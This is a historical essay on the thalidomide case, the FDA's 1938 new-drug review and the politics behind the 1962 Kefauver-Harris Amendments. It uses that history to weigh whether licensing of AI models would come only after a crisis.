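# Thalidomide, the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments and Crisis-Driven Licensing

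## How drugs were licensed before 1962, and the claim about AI

Thalidomide is a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1956. It reached the market in more than 40 countries, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness and to help them sleep. Many of them gave birth to children with stunted or missing limbs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, never approved the drug. In an FDA interview, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann put the toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide and about 17 in the United States. In about seven of the American cases, the parents had brought the drug in from abroad. In the other ten or so, the drug came from American doctors who had received it for testing.

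On October 10, 1962, President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, named after their sponsors, Senator Estes Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris. From then on, a company had to prove a new drug's efficacy as well as its safety. Efficacy means that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

Oddly, the United States rewrote its drug law because of a disaster it had largely escaped. According to an FDA history of the period, Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, kept it off the market under the old law, using powers dating from 1938. The best-known change of 1962 also concerned whether drugs work, although the problem with thalidomide was that it maimed children.

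Drug laws are usually explained as responses to disasters. *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, says that a "therapeutic disaster compelled passage" of the 1962 law, as another had in 1938, and adds that this time the country narrowly averted it. The Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* likewise says that tragedy "once again" moved the government to act. Some people want an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve the most powerful models before their release. In AI policy, people now use this explanation of the 1962 law to predict that such an agency will be created only after an AI disaster, and then quickly.

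### The 1938 procedure

Before 1938 a company could start selling a new medicine without consulting any federal agency. The drug law of 1906 dealt only with adulterated and mislabelled products, and only once they were on the market. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the law professor David Cavers described the FDA of those years as a policing organisation that acted after the event. Cavers had helped draft the replacement bill in 1933, under instructions to stay within the existing administrative framework. He thought full licensing would have protected consumers far better but was politically impracticable, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems it would raise. The bill acquired its section on new drugs only in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people.

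Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), a company had to decide whether its drug was "new". A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the uses on its label. Even a drug that had passed its safety tests stayed new until doctors had used it "to a material extent or for a material time". The FDA applied the term broadly. Ralph Smith, who ran its New Drug Branch and was later Kelsey's supervisor, explained in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (June 1956) that a new coating, a new dosage or a new combination of old ingredients could be enough to make a drug new. Drugs already on sale before the Act under essentially the same labelling were exempt, and so were vaccines, which had their own licensing law.

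For a new drug, the company filed a new drug application (NDA) containing full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety, a list of components, the exact composition, a description of the manufacturing methods, samples, and the proposed label. The FDA judged the drug's safety for the uses printed on the label. According to Smith, a drug for arthritis or epilepsy, which patients would take for years, needed long animal studies, while an anaesthetic for a single operation needed only short ones.

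Unless the FDA acted, an application "became effective" on the sixtieth day after filing, and the company could then sell the drug. The FDA could postpone that date by written notice, to no later than 180 days after filing. To refuse an application, it had to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, and then make one of four findings: the safety tests were inadequate, the results showed the drug to be unsafe or failed to show it to be safe, the manufacturing was unreliable, or there was too little information to judge the drug's safety. The company could appeal a refusal to a federal district court.

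The burden of proof was on the company, so the FDA could refuse a drug that had not been shown to be safe without having to show that it was dangerous. But the FDA had to act before the deadline, because silence counted as permission. In a memoir that the FDA published, Kelsey recalled that each application brought a reminder on its fifty-ninth day, for fear that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and a drug would go on sale by default. She understood that this had happened once. When she arrived in 1960, about a dozen medical officers were reviewing applications, several of them half-time.

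In practice, reviewers seldom had to refuse an application formally. They wrote to tell the company that its application was incomplete, listed the deficiencies and waited for it to resubmit. A chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer each read the file, and an objection from any one of them could hold it up. According to Smith, companies had filed 10,350 applications by the end of January 1956, and 7,365 had become effective. About a fifth of the recent applications were for veterinary products. Of the roughly 3,000 that had not become effective, some 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn about 500, usually after the FDA objected that they had not shown safety. Another 600 or so concerned products that turned out not to be new drugs, and about 100 were still pending. Smith's breakdown has no category for formal refusals.

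The FDA could also suspend an application after sales had begun if experience showed the drug was unsafe. Kelsey remembered this procedure as tedious, which gave reviewers a good reason to settle every doubt beforehand.

So the agency had real power over unsafe drugs before 1962. But in the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA commissioner, called the earlier agency a "helpless bystander" to the flow of unproven medicines. Her description is more accurate for efficacy than for safety review, where it is hard to reconcile with Smith's finding that more than a fifth of applications stalled as incomplete or were withdrawn.

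### What the 1938 law left out

The Act required reports showing "whether or not such drug is safe for use", but had no matching phrase about whether the drug worked. In 1962, the U.S. Congress inserted "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the old sections. Lemke (1979) wrote in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a review for a Senate committee, that until then manufacturers had only to prove that a drug was safe.

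In practice, the line between safety and effectiveness was less clear. No drug is perfectly safe, and Smith wrote that the FDA approved some drugs it knew to be dangerous if they could save or prolong life and no safer remedy existed. A reviewer cannot make that judgment without some view of whether the drug works. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the agency also sometimes demanded proof that a new drug worked if it was for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat, because a worthless drug is unsafe when a patient takes it in place of a good one. The FDA could not demand this proof for drugs that treated less serious conditions. When it later re-examined the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

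False claims of efficacy were still illegal. But while a company had to satisfy the FDA that a drug was safe before first selling it, the FDA generally could challenge efficacy claims only once the drug was on sale, by going to court and proving that the label was false or misleading. Under the 1906 law, the government had also had to prove fraud, and Cavers described how it spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims removed from the label of a remedy that had started out as a horse liniment. The 1938 Act dropped the need to prove fraud.

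The other gap concerned drugs that were still being tested. An application needed evidence from patients, so doctors had to use a drug before the company could apply to the FDA. Congress therefore told the government to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that companies could send these drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as the label identified them as investigational. Before 1962 the FDA often did not know who had a drug. Kelsey had a list of thirty or forty doctors who were testing thalidomide, but more than 1,000 had received it. Today a company needs the FDA's permission before it gives an unapproved drug to human subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*.

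### What counts as licensing

Under licensing, or approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it further, until a regulator approves it based on tests the company must run. This definition follows Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which insists that the regulator use the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

A disclosure rule requires companies to report information to the government without giving it a veto over release. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, took this approach by requiring developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results. Liability applies after harm has happened, when a court makes the company pay, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful. Under voluntary testing, a company picks its own tests and decides what to do about bad results. All three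 can exist alongside licensing, as they do in medicine, so an argument for one of them is not automatically an argument against another.

Carpenter and Ezell explain why the link matters. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the company would set for itself, so the company tests more, and it follows the regulator's ideas of good testing because it needs approval. Most of the cost of licensing comes from those experiments rather than from the agency's decision. A drug company also expects to return with its next product, which gives it a reason to behave well with the current one. None of this depends on companies being reckless. Smith thought that most new drugs would probably have been safe without government control, but that preventing even rare injuries justified the procedure.

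By this definition, the United States was already licensing drugs in 1938, but the licensing was weak. The regulator's veto expired if it wasn't used, the standard of proof covered only safety, and the regulator had little authority over experiments on people. Crises are said to bring about strong licensing, which requires explicit approval before sale, lets the regulator set the standard of evidence, and gives it authority over the testing itself. The difference matters for the AI argument because Congress in 1962 strengthened a licensing system that had existed for 24 years, with an agency and established practices. The 1962 law is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about whether a disaster would lead a legislature to create a licensing system where none existed.

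### Three propositions

The claim that strong licensing follows disaster runs together three propositions, and somebody could accept any one of them and reject the others:

- Necessity: legislatures do not adopt strong licensing without a crisis.
- Sufficiency: when a crisis comes, they do adopt it.
- Fit: the law they adopt addresses the harm that prompted it.

The advice for AI depends on the answers. If a crisis is necessary, campaigning for licensing in quiet times is useful only as preparation. If a crisis is sufficient, campaigners can more or less wait. If laws made in a crisis tend to fit the problem badly, it matters a great deal which bill has already been drafted when the crisis arrives.

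The claim that strong licensing requires a crisis is the strongest of the three. A toxicologist gives a typical version in The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, saying "it took a disaster like this" to get senators to empower the FDA. One clear case of a licensing law passed without a crisis would refute the strict version. In the same chapter of its history that credits disasters for the laws of 1938 and 1962, the FDA describes laws on pesticide residues (1954), food additives (1958) and color additives (1960), which made manufacturers establish the safety of their chemicals. The agency traces these laws to congressional hearings and mentions no disaster. A scare may have prompted one of them, or they may fall short of strong licensing, but they are the right kind of case to check.

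The proposition also depends on what counts as a "crisis". In the United States thalidomide was a near miss, meaning that the country largely escaped a serious harm that could easily have reached it. If near misses, disasters abroad and alarming reports all count, then almost every law has a crisis behind it, and the claim that a crisis is necessary becomes true by definition. Anyone who applies the proposition to AI has to say beforehand what would count as a crisis.

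Testing whether a crisis is sufficient to produce licensing requires the opposite search. One has to start from crises and follow them forward, including those after which the legislature did nothing, which don't appear in a history of successful laws. Thalidomide is useful because the same drug did the same damage in dozens of countries, whose governments could then respond differently. A single ignored disaster would disprove the strict claim that a crisis always leads to licensing. The milder claim, that a crisis makes licensing more likely, is easier to believe, but testing it requires comparing how often licensing passes after a crisis with how often it passes in ordinary years.

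To judge how well the law fit the injury, one can ask whether each provision would have kept thalidomide away from the people it harmed. The obvious test case is the ten or so American children whose mothers got the drug through the supposed trials. The next question, what the law did over the following decades, takes statistics to answer.

The 1962 case cannot show by itself whether a crisis is necessary or sufficient for a law, because it had both. A law passed without a crisis would disprove necessity, and a crisis that produced no law would disprove sufficiency. Adding the 1938 case is of limited help, because it involved the same country and agency, and people remember both cases because they led to laws.

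A single case can still show how a law came about if the record is good enough, as it is for 1962. Kefauver opened his hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly out of concern about high prices, and he had a bill before the Senate in 1961, well before the American public had heard of thalidomide. This makes it possible to compare the bill before and after the news broke.

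## Thalidomide in the United States, 1960–1962

Thalidomide was a commercial success in Europe long before Americans heard it was dangerous. Grünenthal officially launched it in West Germany on October 1, 1957 (Geraghty, 2001, *Protecting the Public*). Doctors liked it because patients could apparently survive a large dose, whereas an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day (UChicago Medicine, *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*). Nobody had recognised the first sign of harm. In 1956 a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears that Christmas Day (Scientific American, *Was Thalidomide Safe?*).

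According to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a survivors' group's account, Grünenthal licensed thalidomide to Smith, Kline & French from 1956 to 1958, and then from 1958 to the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati, part of Richardson-Merrell. In September 1960 Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the drug as Kevadon. The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) writes that Merrell was confident enough to have five tons ready in American warehouses.

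### Kelsey's review

Frances Kelsey started at the FDA on August 1, 1960, and thalidomide was one of the first two applications she reviewed. In her FDA memoir, she recalled that her supervisors chose it for her because a sleeping pill looked easy to review. Lee Geismar, a chemist, and Jiro Oyama, a pharmacologist, reviewed the file with her.

All three found problems in their first review. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original chemical papers. Oyama thought the animal results looked good but asked how much of the drug the animals had absorbed, because their survival on huge doses proved little if most of it passed straight through them. According to TIME's August 1962 article *The Thalidomide Disaster*, Kelsey was puzzled that a sleeping pill did not put animals to sleep and wondered how else their response might differ from people's. Her main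 complaint was about the evidence from patients. Merrell had submitted reports from about thirty doctors, but many of the reports were closer to testimonials than to studies, and Merrell's claims for the drug went well beyond them.

Within sixty days, the FDA wrote back that the application was incomplete. Merrell sent more material, which started a new sixty-day period, and the reviewers found this incomplete too. By repeating this step, the FDA kept Kevadon off the market for more than a year. Glauberman (1997), in *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, notes that the 180-day limit on postponement could have caused trouble in the thalidomide case but did not.

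The FDA never formally refused Merrell's thalidomide application, although many accounts say that it rejected the drug. The application was still pending when Merrell withdrew it on March 8, 1962. As far as Kelsey knew, the company did so voluntarily. Geraghty writes that Kelsey rejected the application twice, and the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says that she "refused to approve" it. The FDA's wording is defensible, since she never let the application take effect.

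Kelsey's second objection came from the *British Medical Journal* of December 31, 1960, in which a doctor named Leslie Florence described patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. They had tingling in the feet and later the hands, cold extremities, night cramps and some unsteadiness, according to the review article *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. This condition, peripheral neuritis, was severe and possibly permanent in some patients.

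Accounts of the case often misdate this step. Glauberman writes that Kelsey was worried about nerve damage in November 1960, before Florence's letter had appeared, and Geraghty writes that she read the letter that December. Kelsey remembered that the mail was late, probably because of a strike, and that she saw the journal issue only in late January or early February 1961. By her dating, the FDA first held up the drug because Merrell had not shown it to be safe, not because of any known side effect.

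Kelsey wrote to Merrell at once for more information. Joseph Murray, the company's contact with the FDA, had seen the letter at about the same time she had, and had since spoken to her by phone more than once without mentioning it. European labels already carried a warning about neuritis, and Kelsey later learned that neuritis was the main reason Germany had made the drug available only on prescription. Murray went to Europe and came back suggesting that poor diet might be responsible. The FDA was unimpressed and told Merrell to ask its American investigators about nerve symptoms, which turned up several cases. On May 25, 1961, Kelsey sent Murray a letter, which he thought slightly libellous, saying that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

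The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves and a fetus might be exposed to it for up to nine. Such risks were a current concern at the FDA, where several doctors were working on drug safety in infants. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had poisoned small babies whose livers could not break it down, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey also had her own research to draw on. Geraghty describes wartime experiments in which Kelsey and her colleagues found that rabbit embryos could not metabolise the malaria drug quinine, although adult rabbits did so quickly.

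Glauberman mentions a dispute over whether Kelsey suspected that thalidomide caused birth defects. By her own account, she had no particular injury in mind, and certainly not missing arms or legs. She wanted evidence of safety, and Merrell had only one study, in which women had taken the drug late in pregnancy. The company would not carry out another, but it agreed to a label warning that women should not take Kevadon during pregnancy because its effects were unknown.

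Merrell was impatient because sedatives sold best at Christmas, and the company had already missed one Christmas and was about to miss a second. Murray called, wrote and visited, and in September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue its case. Kelsey recalled that the investigators stopped criticizing the agency once somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because everyone could see that there were no data.

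### Lenz, McBride and the withdrawal

The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to birth defects by questioning families. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Lenz first sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies and to their doctors, and about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked specifically about the drug, half did. Lenz warned Grünenthal on November 15, 1961, and announced his suspicion at a paediatric meeting on November 20. The company took the drug off the German market before the end of the month.

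William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reached the same conclusion independently. He reported it in 1961 to Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain and Australia, and *The Lancet* printed his letter that December. According to EDSITEment, an American education site, a Distillers salesman had first pitched the drug to him on September 16, 1960, the same month Merrell filed its American application.

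It had taken four years of sales to get this far, partly because the drug harmed the fetus at doses that did the mother no harm beyond some drowsiness. The American samples confused matters further. Kelsey writes in her memoir that a German investigator, H. Weicker, asked American medical centres whether they had seen more limb defects. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he expected cases everywhere and discounted the Cincinnati reports.

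Grünenthal told Merrell about the withdrawal on November 29, and Murray phoned Kelsey with the news the next day. Kelsey later admitted that she was very surprised.

### The American samples

Merrell stopped its trials and wrote to doctors on December 5, 1961. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that 37 American doctors got this letter. They were the ones named in the application, so the FDA knew of no others. Kelsey had earlier asked Merrell to question its investigators about nerve damage, but her letter referred to patients who had taken the drug for about four months or longer. She thought this wording gave the company an excuse to leave everyone else out.

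Most of the others had received thalidomide through a sales campaign. In Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S*, Jennifer Vanderbes, who spent years in the archives for a book on the American victims, says that a few hundred Merrell salesmen met in a Cincinnati hotel in 1960 and were told to take the drug to hospitals around the country. The salesmen told doctors that approval was close and, according to Kelsey, that they needn't worry much about keeping records.

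The FDA learned the scale of this only in the spring of 1962. On April 6 Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks investigating the epidemic in Germany. Taussig showed them photographs and case histories. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for the name of every doctor who had received the drug, and on April 25 Merrell sent a list of more than 1,000. The company reported its recall complete on July 20, nearly eight months after Grünenthal withdrew the drug and five days after a newspaper story made Kelsey famous. The government had issued no public warning before then.

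The official figures rose quickly that summer. In a July 27 news report reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Dr. Kelsey Says Several Hundred Americans Took Thalidomide*, Kelsey spoke of several hundred users. On August 7 the health department announced more than 15,000 and said that inspectors had found no abnormal births. Ten days later the FDA raised the figure to nearly 20,000 patients, of whom 3,760 were women of childbearing age and 624 had been pregnant, and it had by then heard of three abnormal births. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* gives these August figures. By September 13 the agency was reporting at least 10 deformed babies, 1,267 doctors and more than 2.5 million tablets, according to Real Time 1960s' *FDA Says Some U.S. Mothers Took Thalidomide*. Tantibanchachai gives a minimum of 207 pregnant patients, far fewer than the 624 the FDA had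 counted in August.

### Why the victim counts differ

The FDA's final count was 17 affected births, about ten of them traced to American samples. The survivors' group puts the number traced to American samples at nine. But Vanderbes estimates that thalidomide injured a couple of hundred Americans and that about a hundred of them are still alive.

The FDA's search for cases was bound to miss people. Its inspectors interviewed the doctors on Merrell's list, but those doctors had given tablets to colleagues, friends and relatives who were not on it. More than a third of the doctors interviewed had not followed up with the patients who took the drug, and some could no longer identify them. Others denied giving out the drug or refused to talk, according to The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020), which draws on more than 1,300 pages of FDA files.

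The inspectors were also building a criminal case against Merrell, and they dropped cases of birth defects that did not help it. In one, the FDA concluded that thalidomide from a doctor in the Merrell trial had harmed the child, but the doctor had prescribed it to the baby's grandfather, who gave it to his daughter, so the agency closed the file. In 1963 the FDA's lawyers listed 24 counts against Merrell, including marketing an unapproved drug. The Justice Department declined to prosecute in September 1964, stating in its letter that only one malformed American baby had been born to a mother who took Kevadon, and someone wrote "Not correct" in the margin.

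Kelsey acknowledged that the count of 17 cases might be incomplete, because many patients did not know what they had taken, some parents wanted no publicity, and nobody could count the miscarriages and stillbirths. She still thought there were probably not many more cases.

The higher estimate is weak for a different reason, because hardly any of the additional survivors can prove that their mothers took thalidomide. Doctors had recognised similar limb defects for centuries before the drug existed, so some people who believe they are victims may be mistaken. Wadman's *Lawsuit Blames Thalidomide for More Birth Defects*, published on the fiftieth anniversary of the German news, reported that thirteen Americans had sued four companies over their injuries. Dozens more followed. Their claims have been tied up for years in disputes over whether they were filed too late.

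Still, some evidence of further cases is hard to dismiss. Scientific American reports that about five babies with similar limb defects were born in 1962 at a single Cincinnati hospital, when obstetricians there were giving out samples. One of the five is among the government's 17. Another, Jean Grover, learned only in her fifties that thalidomide had circulated in the United States. The figure of 17 is best read as the number of cases the FDA could document and chose to keep. The real total is very likely higher, perhaps several times higher, but nobody can establish it from the surviving records. *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, 2026) reported in September 2026 that American survivors were still campaigning for government recognition.

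On any of these estimates, the United States had far fewer victims than it would have if pharmacies had sold the drug. But thalidomide did reach American patients, contrary to common belief.

### What kept the drug off the market

The 1938 law was partly responsible for keeping thalidomide off the American market. Without it, Merrell could have been selling Kevadon by Christmas 1960, almost a year before Lenz's warning. The law put the burden of proof on Merrell, so the reviewers could hold the drug back without knowing what was wrong with it.

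But the law depended on the people applying it. Geraghty writes that Kelsey "single-handedly" averted the tragedy. Kelsey called it a team effort, and Warsh notes that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter does too in his history of the agency. The chemist's questions alone could have stalled the application, and they were still not completely settled on January 6, 1961, so a more relaxed medical officer might have made no difference in the first few months. Kelsey's judgement mattered more from February onwards, when she refused to accept Merrell's reassurances about nerve damage and later asked about pregnancy.

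How much the outcome also owed to luck depends on what the FDA would have done if the German findings had come later. In *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024), an article hostile to the 1962 law, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the agency would have approved the drug. They say that Kelsey was simply waiting for more information, that nothing in the data pointed to birth defects, and that the link was discovered in Germany and Australia. Tantibanchachai reports that Taussig, who campaigned for stricter drug laws and so had no reason to belittle regulation, was also convinced the American system would have let thalidomide through.

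Kelsey's memoir contains the best evidence for this view. By the autumn of 1961, Merrell had accepted label warnings about both neuritis and pregnancy. The FDA had allowed other drugs onto the market with a statement that their safety in pregnancy was unknown, and the two sides had discussed doing the same for Kevadon. Kelsey was asking for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Reports of a few dozen healthy babies might have satisfied her, especially if the mothers had started the drug after the early weeks of pregnancy, when it harms the fetus.

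Hooper and Henderson go further and suggest that the delay was an accident. They cite a former colleague, Solomon Steiner, who says that Kelsey lost part of Merrell's file and kept asking for more information partly to hide the loss. This evidence is weak. Steiner is supposed to have worked with her at the drug company Lederle after her FDA career, but she stayed at the FDA until she was 90, and the Lederle connection in her memoir is a teaching fellowship in South Dakota in the 1950s. Lost papers would also not explain the chemist's objections or the May 1961 letter accusing Merrell of withholding what it knew.

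Each of the FDA's delays followed from a real gap in the evidence, so the agency was not merely slow. Its reviewers had found one serious harm, nerve damage, before anyone connected the drug with birth defects. They had also asked whether it was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell had no answer. If Merrell had taken the question seriously, it might have looked for babies whose mothers had taken the drug in early pregnancy, and some of those babies were in Cincinnati. Kelsey also recalled that Merrell never quite met her demands on neuritis, so approval was not imminent when news of the birth defects arrived.

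This reply shows that the review was competent, but not that it would have ended in a refusal. If Lenz had made his discovery a year later, Kevadon would most likely have gone on sale in 1962 with two warnings on its label. The pregnancy warning would have protected some women, but done little for those who took the sleeping pill before they knew they were pregnant.

The law and its reviewers delayed approval by about a year, and in that time doctors abroad discovered the drug's harms. They could do so only because thousands of women in other countries had already taken it. Hooper and Henderson compare those women to canaries in a coal mine, and object that a regulator who relies on delay also keeps good drugs from people who need them. With thalidomide, the delay did Americans little harm because they had other sleeping pills.

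## How Congress passed the 1962 amendments

While Merrell waited for Kelsey's answer, a Senate subcommittee was investigating the drug industry for reasons unrelated to thalidomide. Its chairman, Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, had made his name with televised hearings on organised crime. After losing the 1956 vice-presidential race, he turned to big business. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, he investigated steel and cars first and announced in 1959 that drugs were next. His antitrust and monopoly subcommittee was part of the Senate Judiciary Committee, so any bill he wrote would have to get through a committee concerned with law and competition rather than health.

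### Hearings about prices

The hearings opened on December 7, 1959, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970). Kefauver wanted to know why drugs cost so much, and his staff had already found enormous markups, first on antibiotics. Wilkening (2021) reports that for almost a decade many manufacturers had charged the same price, $5.10, for sixteen tablets of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. About 1,300 companies were making drugs with FDA approval, but 22 dominated the trade, and small manufacturers testified that they avoided competing directly with the large ones. Antibiotic prices fell for the first time after the hearings, although no new law required it.

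Efficacy came up because the companies defended their prices by saying that research was expensive, which led to questions about what the research consisted of. William Goodrich, the FDA's lawyer, later said that the industry had stepped into a "bear trap". The FDA historian Suzanne Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that Goodrich knew from the applications that much of the science amounted to testimonials. A company doctor would leave samples with a local physician and get back a letter saying that eight patients had tried the drug and all got along fine. A former medical director of Squibb told the senators that research naturally produces many failures, and that the trouble was how many of them the companies sold. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, testified that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were almost impossible to find. He also called it shocking that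 the FDA did not regulate experimental drugs at all before patients received them.

Advertising turned out to be just as bad. The FDA historian John Swann gives the example of a company that sold one form of nitroglycerin by citing a medical article that praised a quite different form.

So an investigation of prices led, more or less by accident, to the public case for making companies prove that their drugs work. Kefauver and four other members of the Judiciary Committee later made this case in a separate report on the bill. They wrote that doctors could not keep up with 400 new drugs a year and that useless drugs harmed patients by displacing ones that worked, an argument that did not depend on birth defects.

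### The bill before thalidomide became news

On April 12, 1961, Kefauver and Senator Philip Hart of Michigan introduced their bill, S. 1552. It would have required drug manufacturers to hold a licence and prove that their drugs were effective, controlled their advertising, and encouraged doctors to prescribe by generic name. It would also have weakened their patents, which gave them 17 years without competition. According to Swann, the bill would also have given the FDA more control over drug trials.

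The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed the bill. The industry was partly responsible for the doctors' opposition. Tobbell describes in *Allied Against Reform* how drug companies asked academic physicians to join them, appealing to a shared worry about government oversight of treatment.

The Kennedy administration was mostly busy with other things. Wilbur Cohen, who handled legislation for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), the FDA's parent department, was working up to seventeen hours a day on the education and Medicare bills. He called S. 1552 "problem number 37" in a 1973 interview with the historian Richard McFadyen, published as the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974). In September 1961, HEW Secretary Abraham Ribicoff told Kefauver's subcommittee that he supported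 its aims but not its bill. Cohen said this was the usual reply to anything complicated that was low on the president's list.

Kennedy's people also found Kefauver hard to read and suspected that he still wanted to be president. They liked his chief economist, John Blair, even less. When information from a White House meeting appeared in a newspaper column, Kennedy blamed Blair and told Cohen never to let him back into the building.

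The administration began to take an interest in the spring of 1962. In a mid-March message to Congress on consumer protection, Kennedy said that doctors and patients should be able to trust that any drug on the market was safe and effective, and that its advertising gave the full facts. Kefauver had wanted the message to endorse S. 1552 by number, but the White House left out all bill numbers. On April 10 Kennedy wrote to James Eastland, the Mississippi Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, urging him to strengthen the bill. Among other things, he wanted HEW to be able to withdraw a drug from the market if there was substantial doubt it worked. In May Representative Oren Harris introduced a separate bill in the House, which the FDA had drafted.

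By then the subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. Cohen recalled that Kennedy once asked him to rescue them by bargaining with Kefauver over the numbers, for instance by giving drugs eight years of patent protection instead of 17. Cohen answered that Kefauver's agreement would not win any more votes, because the Republicans Everett Dirksen and Roman Hruska would still be opposed and Eastland would not help. He said he would not do it unless Kennedy ordered him to, and Kennedy did not. Cohen could place the conversation only between the March message and August, but his account, like the rest of the record, shows that the patent provisions were failing for lack of votes despite the president's sympathy.

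### The June compromise

Cohen and a White House aide, Myer Feldman, went to see Eastland, probably at the end of May, to get some bill out of the committee. Eastland did not care about the bill, according to Cohen, but was willing to do the administration a favour. He told Cohen to go into the next room and said he would accept whatever Cohen and the men there agreed on. The two who mattered were Peter Chumbris, counsel to the committee's Republicans, and Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug companies.

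Nobody from Kefauver's staff took part. Cohen said this was because Kefauver's position was already well known, but the other side had not yet made a firm offer. He also preferred to bargain directly with Cutler because Dirksen and Hruska would have left to consult the companies and come back the next day.

The talks continued with Cohen's assistant, Jerome Sonosky, and included a session on June 8 that Kefauver later made famous as the "secret meeting". The talks produced twelve amendments. Dirksen offered them in the subcommittee, where Kefauver first heard about them. According to McFadyen, the twelve "had really sort of gutted the bill".

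Kefauver telephoned Cohen, then denounced the affair on the Senate floor and said that Cohen had denied knowing anything about the amendments. Eleven years later, Cohen told McFadyen that the department had helped work them out and that he had misunderstood Kefauver's question on the phone. His account of the call is weak evidence, because he was defending himself and could not remember what the twelve amendments were. But he had little reason to invent the department's part in the bargain, which had embarrassed the department at the time. Eastland had also told the Senate that high officials at HEW supported the amendments.

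About two weeks later, between June 19 and 22, Ribicoff told a House committee that HEW did not support them. Cohen guessed that Kefauver had put pressure on somebody. The administration publicly abandoned the compromise more than three weeks before thalidomide was front-page news, so the news cannot explain that change. The administration still had no way to pass anything stronger. According to McFadyen, everybody was saying that the bill would die when Congress ran out of time.

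### Mintz's report and the August amendments

By the spring of 1962, anyone in Washington could have found out about thalidomide. Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug the previous November, and Helen Taussig had returned from Germany and told Congress what she had seen. The *New York Times* and a wire service carried a couple of reports, but Swann says that it "basically ended there".

Then, on July 15, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz headlined "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", as Capital & Main recounts. Kefauver's staff had given Mintz the story, according to both Swann and *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA. A review of the book in the magazine Asterisk quotes Carpenter calling the article "a carefully timed leak" meant to influence the pending bill. Mintz confirmed the details with the FDA before publishing.

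The disaster was real, but its effect on Congress depended partly on Kefauver's staff, who leaked the story when they needed votes. The facts had been available for months without advancing the bill. Mintz's article added an American heroine and told readers how close the danger had come.

The Judiciary Committee sent its weakened bill to the full Senate on July 19, four days after the article. The news may have hurried the committee, but the bill's text still reflected the bargaining in June.

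On August 1 Kelsey testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Kennedy asked for stronger drug laws at a news conference. According to Real Time 1960s' *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws*, he said that "we ought to be tougher" about experimental drugs. Two days later he sent Eastland draft amendments that he called essential (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962), dated August 11, still predicted that the Senate would receive a much weaker bill than Kefauver had wanted. But Eastland's committee took the bill back, reviewed it again and recommended amendments to strengthen it on August 20.

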